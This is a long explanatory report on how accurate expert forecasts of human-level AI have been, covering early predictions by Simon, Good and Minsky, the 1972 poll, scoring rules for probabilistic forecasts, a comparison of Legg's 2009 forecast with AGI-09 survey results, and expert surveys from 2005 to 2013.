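# How accurate expert forecasts of AI timelines have been, and whether early predictions of rapid progress were ignored

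## The claim, its four premises and the background

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when machines will reach some level of ability, usually human level. Forecasters may give a single date or assign probabilities to a range of dates. Computer scientists have published such forecasts since the 1950s. The early ones were so clearly wrong that few researchers made any for about three decades after 1973.

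The rapid progress of recent years has turned this record into evidence about whom to believe now. A common argument from it has four premises:

1. AI experts of the 2000s and early 2010s expected powerful AI too late.
2. A few people in those same years foresaw rapid progress.
3. Other researchers and the wider public systematically ignored those few.
4. Some of today's forecasters, who disagree with most experts and know things from inside the AI laboratories, resemble them.

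The conclusion is that readers should discount the forecasts of today's dissenters less than they do now. Discounting a forecast means moving its probability towards another estimate, such as the expert median. Suppose a dissenter gives an event a 60% chance by 2030 and the median expert gives it 10%. A reader who settles on 15% has discounted the dissenter's forecast heavily, while one who settles on 50% has discounted it only slightly.

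Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Experts could have underestimated the pace of AI progress without anyone else forecasting it reliably better, since a large enough crowd of guessers will always include a few who are right by chance. A writer with a few hundred readers in 2005 may also have little in common with an AI lab employee whose forecasts make the news.

### Terms, and the state of AI in late 2026

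Human-level AI means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though the wording varies by source. In a study of famous AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong and co-authors use "AI" for a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance", while some of the forecasts below concern machines far more capable than any human. A milestone forecast concerns a narrower event that anyone can check, such as a win over the world chess champion or a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

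A forecast is too slow if its date is later than the event and too fast if its date is earlier. These terms replace the usual "pessimistic" and "optimistic", which are misleading because a pessimist about AI may expect it to arrive late or to end badly. An early fast forecaster is someone who, before about 2013, publicly expected human-level AI by about 2030. An outsider is anyone whose view departs from that of most recognised experts, even if they work at a leading laboratory. An outsider can therefore have inside knowledge, which is information from within a laboratory that the public lacks when the forecast is made.

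In late 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder on LessWrong counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Performance on professional work is patchier. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. These mixed results make it hard to score forecasts of human-level AI, a problem the next section discusses.

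### The founders' forecasts, 1957 to 1970

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether AI's history of hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. But several of the best-known quotations look less extravagant, or less reliable, in context.

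Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped build a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, were among the first to put dates on their forecasts. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, Simon gave a talk they had prepared together, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four forecasts. Richard Bellman, of the research institute RAND, had sent in a reply by March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle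 of optimism* (2019).

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the chess forecast was made and thirty years later than it predicted. The talk also included a prediction that machines would come to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but its only date was "a visible future", which is too vague to score.

Simon made an even better-known prediction in 1960, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon listed the work people would keep. His reasoning rested on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. He expected people to keep jobs that call for flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving without a set procedure, and some face-to-face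 service. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions about the division of labour held up remarkably well. That supports Simon's economics more than his technological forecast, because comparative advantage leaves work for people even where machines can do all of it. The context therefore does not soften the claim about capability very much, and no such machines existed by 1980.

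The mathematician I. J. Good went further. Good expected a machine that could design better machines, which would design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The dates kept moving:

- In 1959 Good guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for "a really useful artificial brain". That works out at some time between 1972 and 1989.
- Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978.
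- Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave no year, but Good thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far beyond the cleverest human would exist before the century was out.
- In 1970 the guess was about 1994, give or take ten years.

Over eleven years, then, the central date slipped by fifteen.

Good's reasoning behind the 1978 guess resembles many later arguments. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. Good inferred that the hard part must be building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one at the level of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design.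 Good put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, with an error of one either way in the exponent, which is roughly $50 million to $5 billion. He based this figure on the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites. By 1965 Good thought that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the price.

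This argument gives no reason to choose 1978 in particular, because it doesn't establish how long the lizard will take. Good offered the year "for what it is worth" and added that the whole expectation might be wrong. Good did better on the kind of machine. The 1965 article names "vast artificial neural circuitry" as the most likely basis for the first ultraintelligent machine, and today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. This matters for the second premise because it shows that a forecaster can be right about the mechanism and still be decades out on the date.

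Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". A generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, so this forecast was also too early. A more striking quotation, and the one people often use, comes from a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the article, other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and estimated fifteen years.

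Minsky denied making the statement quoted in Life and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser notes that Darrach also misspelled the robot's name (Shakey), called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely negotiate a straight corridor. Minsky's own later account is also open to question. He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take anything from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls a former associate warning him in 1993 about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous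 utterances". It is safest to leave out the Life quotation, since the 1967 sentence also predicts rapid progress and Minsky certainly wrote it.

Many capable people were not persuaded at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over from people was a distant problem, if it ever arose. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky pressed John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. Minsky offered to bet that machines would read handwriting faster than people, and Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect the winnings.

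The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest criticism in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did. Dreyfus, a sceptic, was therefore one of the first outsiders whom AI experts dismissed and later events supported. Any argument based on neglected outsiders has to include his case, which points towards slower forecasts.

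Muehlhauser guesses that in 1965 he might have been swept up in the optimism about AI after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent with enthusiasts such as Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with the sceptics Shannon and Pierce. He made this guess knowing how events turned out. *AI prediction case study 1*, an analysis of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the field's founders gathered, warns that hindsight convinces people that events could not have gone otherwise and that those present should have realised it.

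### The 1972 poll and the retreat from dates

The founders' statements show what a few prominent people were willing to put in print. The best evidence for the wider field is a 1972 poll, reported in Michie (1973), *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the shares are rounded).

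Those brackets ended in 1992 and 2022. If human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2022, and few people would claim that it had, then about 59% of the respondents predicted it too early and the largest single group was right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI timelines, notes that Michie said almost nothing about the method and left it unclear who ran the survey. Michie himself was cautious about the numbers, writing that an objective basis for prediction was "lacking at present" and that one could only collect samples of opinion.

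The poll is evidence against the familiar joke that AI researchers have always put human-level AI twenty years away. The joke has some support, since Armstrong and Sotala found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common in a database of 95 timeline forecasts, among experts and non-experts alike. But such a database holds forecasts that people chose to publish, and people with an early date have more reason to publish it. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes from the 1972 answers that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very start, but soon came to hold views similar to those of the 2010s.

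Some experts turned to narrower questions. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from human thought. They then ran a Delphi study, a method of collecting expert judgements, in which AI specialists gave dates for prototypes and commercial versions of particular products. These milestone forecasts were much less demanding to make than a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

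After about 1973, experts nearly stopped publishing dates for human-level AI. In 1966 a committee had found no useful machine translation of scientific text and no prospect of any, and the American government cancelled its funding for the work. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Researchers had also run into difficulties themselves. Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, but a few years later, programs that had worked as simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. By 1977 McCarthy had told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that the wait might be five years or five hundred.

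Worries about funding may have encouraged the reticence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* is a historical study of ten men who met in Italy in June 1972 to discuss threats from machine intelligence. It argues that they were disingenuous when they said it was "too early" to speculate about social effects, and that threats to their funding were part of the motive. Their statement was about social effects rather than dates, but a researcher worried about grants had the same reason to avoid speculating about either.

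When investment returned in the early 1980s, the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a human specialist's rules to one narrow job. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Few people took this as a sign that human-level AI was near. Muehlhauser's source lists only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three were based on extrapolating the growth of computer power. Senior researchers warned their juniors against overclaiming. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

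The experts of the 2000s had started their careers in this field. Its most eminent founders had predicted dates that proved wrong, disappointed funders had withdrawn money, and no one had found the objective basis for prediction that Michie wanted. The people still predicting early dates were largely futurists on mailing lists, and a working researcher had little to gain by joining them. Caution was a reasonable response to this history and also protected careers, and the record does not show how much each motive mattered. A researcher who declined to name a date in 1995 might privately have expected human-level AI in 2030 or in 2300, so silence cannot be counted as a forecast of slow progress. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005, so the first premise has to rest on surveys from 2005 onward.

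## What it means for a forecast of human-level AI to be accurate

People who call an AI forecast accurate may mean that the forecaster named the right date, that the forecaster's probabilities matched how often the predicted events happened, or that the errors were not all in the same direction. A forecaster can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Whether the first two premises hold, that experts expected progress to be too slow and that a few other people got it right, therefore depends on which standard a reader uses.

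### Dates, calibration and one-sided error

A forecast that gives a single date is easy to check. Simon and Newell's chess forecast, for example, was thirty years too early. But one correct date may be luck, and a date alone leaves out how sure the forecaster was. "2030, and almost certainly by 2035" is a much more confident forecast than "2030, give or take forty years".

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and human-level AI will arrive at most once, so a forecast of it alone can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration can also be easy to achieve. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that anyone can do it by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

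A reviewer can test for one-sided error using the dates by which forecasters gave events a 50% chance of happening. Events should come before those dates about as often as after them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* applied this test to a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. With only twelve milestones, though, forecasters with no lean would still see a split of nine to three, or something more lopsided, about 15% of the time.

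The timing of a review can also bias its count of forecasts that were too slow or too fast. Suppose researchers give 2040 as their 50% date for a milestone. If the milestone arrives in 2025, a reviewer in 2026 can already count the forecast as too slow. If it hasn't arrived by 2026, the reviewer can't count the forecast as too fast until 2040. A count taken before all the 50% dates have passed will therefore tilt towards "too slow" even when the forecasters are unbiased, unless the reviewer includes only milestones whose dates have passed. Many of the dates experts have given for human-level AI are still in the future, so the same caution applies to the first premise.

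### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, which makes it possible to compare forecasters who were unsure to different degrees. The Brier score is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability given to the event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, a useful benchmark. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that on yes-or-no questions about AI at the forecasting site Metaculus, the users' combined forecast averaged 0.207, which is modestly better than always saying 50%.

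The logarithmic score looks only at the probability given to whatever actually happened:

log score = ln(q)

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, q, the probability given to the actual outcome, is 0.7 and the score is −0.36. If it doesn't rain, q is 0.3 and the score is −1.20. The best possible score on a yes-or-no question is zero. A very confident forecast that turns out wrong scores very badly. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores less than 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the 99% forecast scores −4.6 and the 99.9% forecast scores −6.9.

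The logarithmic score also makes forecasters easy to compare. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the outcome, so we can say that one leads by a factor of two. Readers should shift their relative trust in the forecasters by the same factor, so someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour the leader by two to one.

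Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as awarding forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming the chance is 5%. Under the logarithmic score, stating the true probability scores better, with an average of −0.45 against −0.54.

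Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, ran a similar test on forecasts of dates. They simulated 10,000 products that each failed after a random number of months, and five forecasters with different information and different faults. One had the most information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but expected failures too soon and within too narrow a range. The logarithmic score ranked the correct forecaster first, but a naive score like the one in the die example ranked the overconfident one first. Commentators who praise whoever came closest to the right year are using something like the naive score, so they will tend to favor overconfident forecasters.

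### Scoring a forecast before anyone agrees on the outcome

A forecaster's probability distribution over dates implies a probability F that the event will have happened by today. The forecaster's log score so far is ln(F) if the event has happened and ln(1 − F) if it hasn't. Someone who gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by now would therefore score −1.20 in the first case and −0.36 in the second.

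If the event has not happened yet, this partial score stays part of the final one. The probability that a forecaster gave to 2035, for example, equals the probability of getting past 2026 without the event, multiplied by the probability of 2035 given that. The first factor is already settled. If people disagree about whether the event has happened, a reviewer can calculate the score for each case and see how much the two differ.

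This method works only for some summaries of a forecast. Taggart and colleagues, who work on flood and wind forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, prove that a reviewer can fairly score a median date before all the events have occurred, but not a mean date, because the mean depends on the far future. A forecaster who shifts 5% of the probability from 2050 to 3050 raises the mean by fifty years without changing the probability of any date before 2050, so nothing that happens by 2026 could help a reviewer choose between the old forecast and the new one.

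One can also add up the Brier scores for "has it happened yet?" over every moment up to the present. This is a truncated form of the continuous ranked probability score. It is also proper, but proper rules can rank forecasters differently. One of the five simulated forecasters had full information but expected failures too late. On the complete data, it beat a less informed but unbiased forecaster on the logarithmic score and narrowly lost on the continuous ranked probability score. So a better-informed forecaster can still score worse by misjudging what the information implies, and this caution applies to forecasters who work inside AI laboratories.

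### Two forecasts from 2009

Two forecasts made in the same year are precise enough for this treatment. One is by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted that December, Legg (2009) put the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) at about 2025 and the expected value at 2028, with a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A later post, which the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast read out to Legg in 2023, described the curve as log-normal, with the same mean (2028) and mode (2025). This means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time has a long tail of late dates.

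Those two numbers fix the whole curve. Counting in years from 2009, the mean is 19 and the mode is 16. The standard formulas, in which μ and σ are the centre and spread of the bell curve, give:

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 19

mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 16

Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(3σ²/2) = 19/16, so σ² is about 0.115 and σ is about 0.34. The median, exp(μ), is then 17.9 years, or about 2027. As a check, the shortest range that contains 90% of the probability is 2018 to 2038, close to Legg's stated range of 2018 to 2036.

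Legg's curve gives a roughly 45 to 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. The exact figure depends on whether one counts seventeen or eighteen years from 2009, and 47% is a reasonable value to use.

Retellings often change the forecast slightly. An article carried by the Lifeboat Foundation says Legg announced 50–50 odds by 2028 in the 2011 blog post, but the post gave 2028 as the mean. The mean of a log-normal curve is later than the median, and Legg's curve gives about a 57% chance of arrival by the mean date. Legg has encouraged the simplification by naming 2028 as the 50% date in a written interview from around that time and by telling the podcast in 2023 that there was a 50% chance by 2028. The discrepancy is small here because the curve is narrow. With a σ of 1, the chance of arrival by the mean date would be 69%.

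The other forecast comes from *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), which surveyed 21 people in March 2009 at AGI-09, a meeting in Washington for researchers trying to build general AI. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. They gave dates for four milestones: passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

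We can estimate a probability for 2026 by drawing a straight line between those points. The probability rises from 10% in 2020 to 50% in 2040, or two points a year, which gives 22% in 2026. However, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that curves fitted to three such answers can badly distort an individual's view. One respondent in a later survey gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Here the choice of curve makes little difference, since a log-normal curve through the 10% and 50% points gives 23 to 25%.

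| Does the AI of 2026 count as human-level? | Probability from Legg | Probability from AGI-09 respondents | Who leads, by the ratio of probabilities | Brier scores (Legg, respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 47% | 22% | Legg, by about 2.1 | 0.28, 0.61 |
| No | 53% | 78% | Respondents, by about 1.5 | 0.22, 0.05 |

Legg's forecast leads by a factor of about two if today's AI counts as human-level, and trails by a factor of about one and a half if it doesn't. Neither difference is large. A reader who began with equal trust in both forecasts would end up at about 68 to 32 in Legg's favour if today's AI counts, and 40 to 60 if it doesn't. On the logarithmic score, Legg's forecast comes out ahead on average for anyone who puts the chance that today's AI counts above about one in three.

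If people also agreed that 2026 was the year of arrival, Legg would do better still, having given that year a probability of about 7% against the respondents' 2%. But his forecast will score worse against theirs the longer human-level AI takes to arrive. If it has still not arrived by the end of 2036, Legg will trail by a factor of five or six.

Whether a forecast of human-level AI has come true depends heavily on the definition. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects the wordings used in different surveys. One asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Another asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI of late 2026 has a strong case for meeting the narrower definition but a weak one for meeting the broader. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*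 notes that models still struggle with complex, real-world work, and describes tests in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Legg now separates "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In the interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg treated even minimal AGI as still to come. By that standard, human-level AI has not arrived, and the AGI-09 respondents are ahead for now. Legg also predicted in 2009 that when human-level AI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

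The comparison is also weak because the two sides answered different questions. Legg's forecast was about roughly human-level AGI, and the respondents' was about the Turing test. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, it is unclear which version of the test the respondents had in mind. The organisers encouraged those who asked to think of a one-hour conversation, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. Language models have passed some versions of the test and failed stricter ones, so the respondents' event could have happened while Legg's had not. The respondents also disagreed about how the milestones were related. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that one respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities.

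The 21 also don't represent experts in general, because people who attend a conference on building general AI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do, as AI Impacts notes. Legg expected it even sooner than the 21 did.

Finally, the calculation cannot show whether Legg's confidence was justified. In the comments under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected that 90% confidence in an eighteen-year window needed a good explanation of why people with similar knowledge disagreed. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, within the window, his objection would still apply, because someone with much less reason for confidence could have named the same window.

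### Many milestones, few independent tests

One forecast of one event is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so it helps to look at milestone forecasts, which resolve sooner and in larger numbers. Metaculus likewise considers its own scores uninformative on single questions and interesting only over many. But many questions can provide less evidence than their number suggests when the answers all depend on the same factor.

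Suppose researchers name the date by which they think each of twenty milestones in language, games and programming has a 50% chance of arriving, and fifteen arrive earlier. If the milestones were independent, like coin tosses, unbiased forecasters would see fifteen or more arrive early only about 2% of the time. But progress in all these areas has relied on neural networks trained with growing amounts of computing power. If that trend runs faster than researchers expected, most of the milestones arrive early together, so a single mistake about the trend can make fifteen forecasts too late.

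A standard approximation from statistics puts a number on this. With n outcomes and an average correlation ρ between them, the effective number of independent tests is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty milestones with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about four independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two, and adding more milestones barely helps because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. These correlations are illustrative. The true values for AI milestones are hard to measure because there are so few separate episodes of progress to compare. In its tournaments, Metaculus typically gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

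The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who did well. Someone who bet in 2010 on neural networks and more computing power may have made many correct milestone forecasts that all follow from that one bet. The bet was a good one, but those forecasts are weaker evidence about the next forecast than their number suggests, particularly if the next one depends on something other than the same trend.

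One forecaster can also influence another. Legg told the podcast that his forecast took shape around 2001, after he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Their forecasts are therefore not independent, and if both prove right, that will be closer to one success than to two.

### What older long-range forecasts can teach

Another way to get more data is to study how well people have predicted events of any kind, not just in AI, ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy relies on such forecasts when making grants, so it looked for past forecasting exercises whose accuracy it could assess. It concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

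The forecasts were often too vague to judge. Some were clear, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could be called right or wrong, depending on whether a machine counts if it can do well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it can beat people at chess. Forecasts of human-level AI are now ambiguous in the same way.

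Even when the wording was precise, forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave every forecast 50% confidence, but overconfident if they gave every forecast 90%. Reviewers also usually lacked a simple baseline, such as an extrapolated trend or a poll of educated people, so they couldn't tell a hard forecast from an easy one. And forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since many forecasting exercises had no plan to check the results.

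Open Philanthropy also commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the prediction was nearly right, but the study marked it wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. AI forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way. "Machines will translate well in 2030" may mean that they will first do so that year, or only that they will be doing so by then.

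The best data come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked political experts carefully worded questions with fixed answers. Open Philanthropy found that accuracy declined less on longer-term questions than it had assumed, though people often cite this work for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance about five years out. The experts' probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and about 16 on long-term ones. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones declined somewhat more, with their forecasts explaining about 16% of the variation in outcomes on short-term questions and about 13% on long-term ones. But the long-term questions mostly looked three to five years ahead, while a forecast made in 2009 about AI in 2026 had to look seventeen years ahead.

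## What AI experts predicted between 2005 and 2013

AI Impacts lists twelve surveys from these years on how far away human-level AI was. The reported median dates ranged from 2035 to 2085, and at one conference 41% of voters said full human-level AI would never come. Differences in wording explain part of the spread. The organisers also chose very different groups as experts. Some asked prominent AI researchers or people trying to build general AI, while others asked philosophers, or technologists who mostly worked on something else.

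It is unclear whose opinion should count most. A specialist in speech recognition knows how fast that part of the field is moving, but may never have needed a view on human-level AI. People trying to build general AI have probably thought about it for years, but may have chosen the work because they thought success was likely. AI Impacts suggests that they have the most relevant expertise and are also the most likely to be biased towards early dates. The first premise, that experts expected powerful AI too late, could therefore be true of only one of these groups.

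### Broad audiences, 2005 to 2007

The median date furthest in the future came from people who mostly did not work on AI. In a survey published in 2005, William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science when a large number of inventions would arrive. Their median answer for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*.

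In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the field's founding workshop. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, a group of graduate students and a few theorists. They voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless handsets. The organisers did not publish the results, but the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom later obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question was about the earliest that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence":

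| Answer | Votes (of 123) |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 |
| More than 50 years | 50 |
| Never | 50 |

Of the 123 voters, 100 (81%) chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Some summaries give 82% because they add two rounded percentages. The vote is the best evidence from the period that AI researchers expected slow progress.

But "every other aspect" is a very demanding standard. The same audience also voted that day on when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 said within 50 years, including five who thought people already understood enough. That is 49%, compared with 19% on the first question, and the share answering "never" fell from 41% to 21%. Some voters may have thought that building the machine would take decades longer than understanding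 the brain. Even so, the gap suggests that many who answered "never" to the first question were rejecting its strict wording rather than machine thought in general.

The largest survey was conducted online in 2007 by the futurist Bruce Klein, who asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He received 888 replies, with a median between 2030 and 2050. Despite its size, the survey is one of the hardest to interpret because nobody knows whom the sample represents. AI Impacts could establish only that the respondents were "friends" of some kind.

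### People who had already taken an interest

Attendees at meetings about general AI gave earlier dates than the AI@50 audience. Among AGI-09 respondents, the median estimate for when AI would pass the Turing test was 2040. At the same conference two years later, nearly half of 60 participants expected artificial general intelligence before 2030, and nearly 90% expected it before 2100, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018).

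In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop on machine intelligence with a more mixed audience. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports answers from 35 people, about 41% of those present. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

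The people in this group disagreed widely. A quarter of those who gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI put it at 2040 or earlier, and another quarter at 2080 or later. The earliest answer was 2030 and the latest was 3050. None of the 35 thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2026.

The same respondents also forecast whether IBM's Watson would beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! a month later. The median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance. Watson won, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.13, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Respondents could also name any milestone that would lead them to expect human-level AI within five years. Most answers involved simulated animals or child-like machines, but one person's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. Given the mathematical results of 2026, that respondent might now expect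 human-level AI by about 2031.

The earliest median came from Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 people by email in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 of them gave dates for all three probabilities, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Kruel's wording helps explain why these dates are so early. He typically asked about AI that could match or beat people, "perhaps unevenly", at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, which wouldn't require social skills or a body. He also told people to assume favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe. The sample probably matters too, since AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 interviewees with usable forecasts as researchers in general AI, far more than their share of the field.

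### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, which makes it easier to separate the effect of wording from that of who answered. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing.

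| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
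| All replies | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Writers usually quote the bottom row, but its median of 2040 depends heavily on the people at the general AI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. In the other three groups the median was 2048 or 2050. AI Impacts' summary table obscures this difference by listing 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, which are the figures for all replies together. The paper and the survey's results page at PT-AI both give 2024, 2050 and 2070 for that group.

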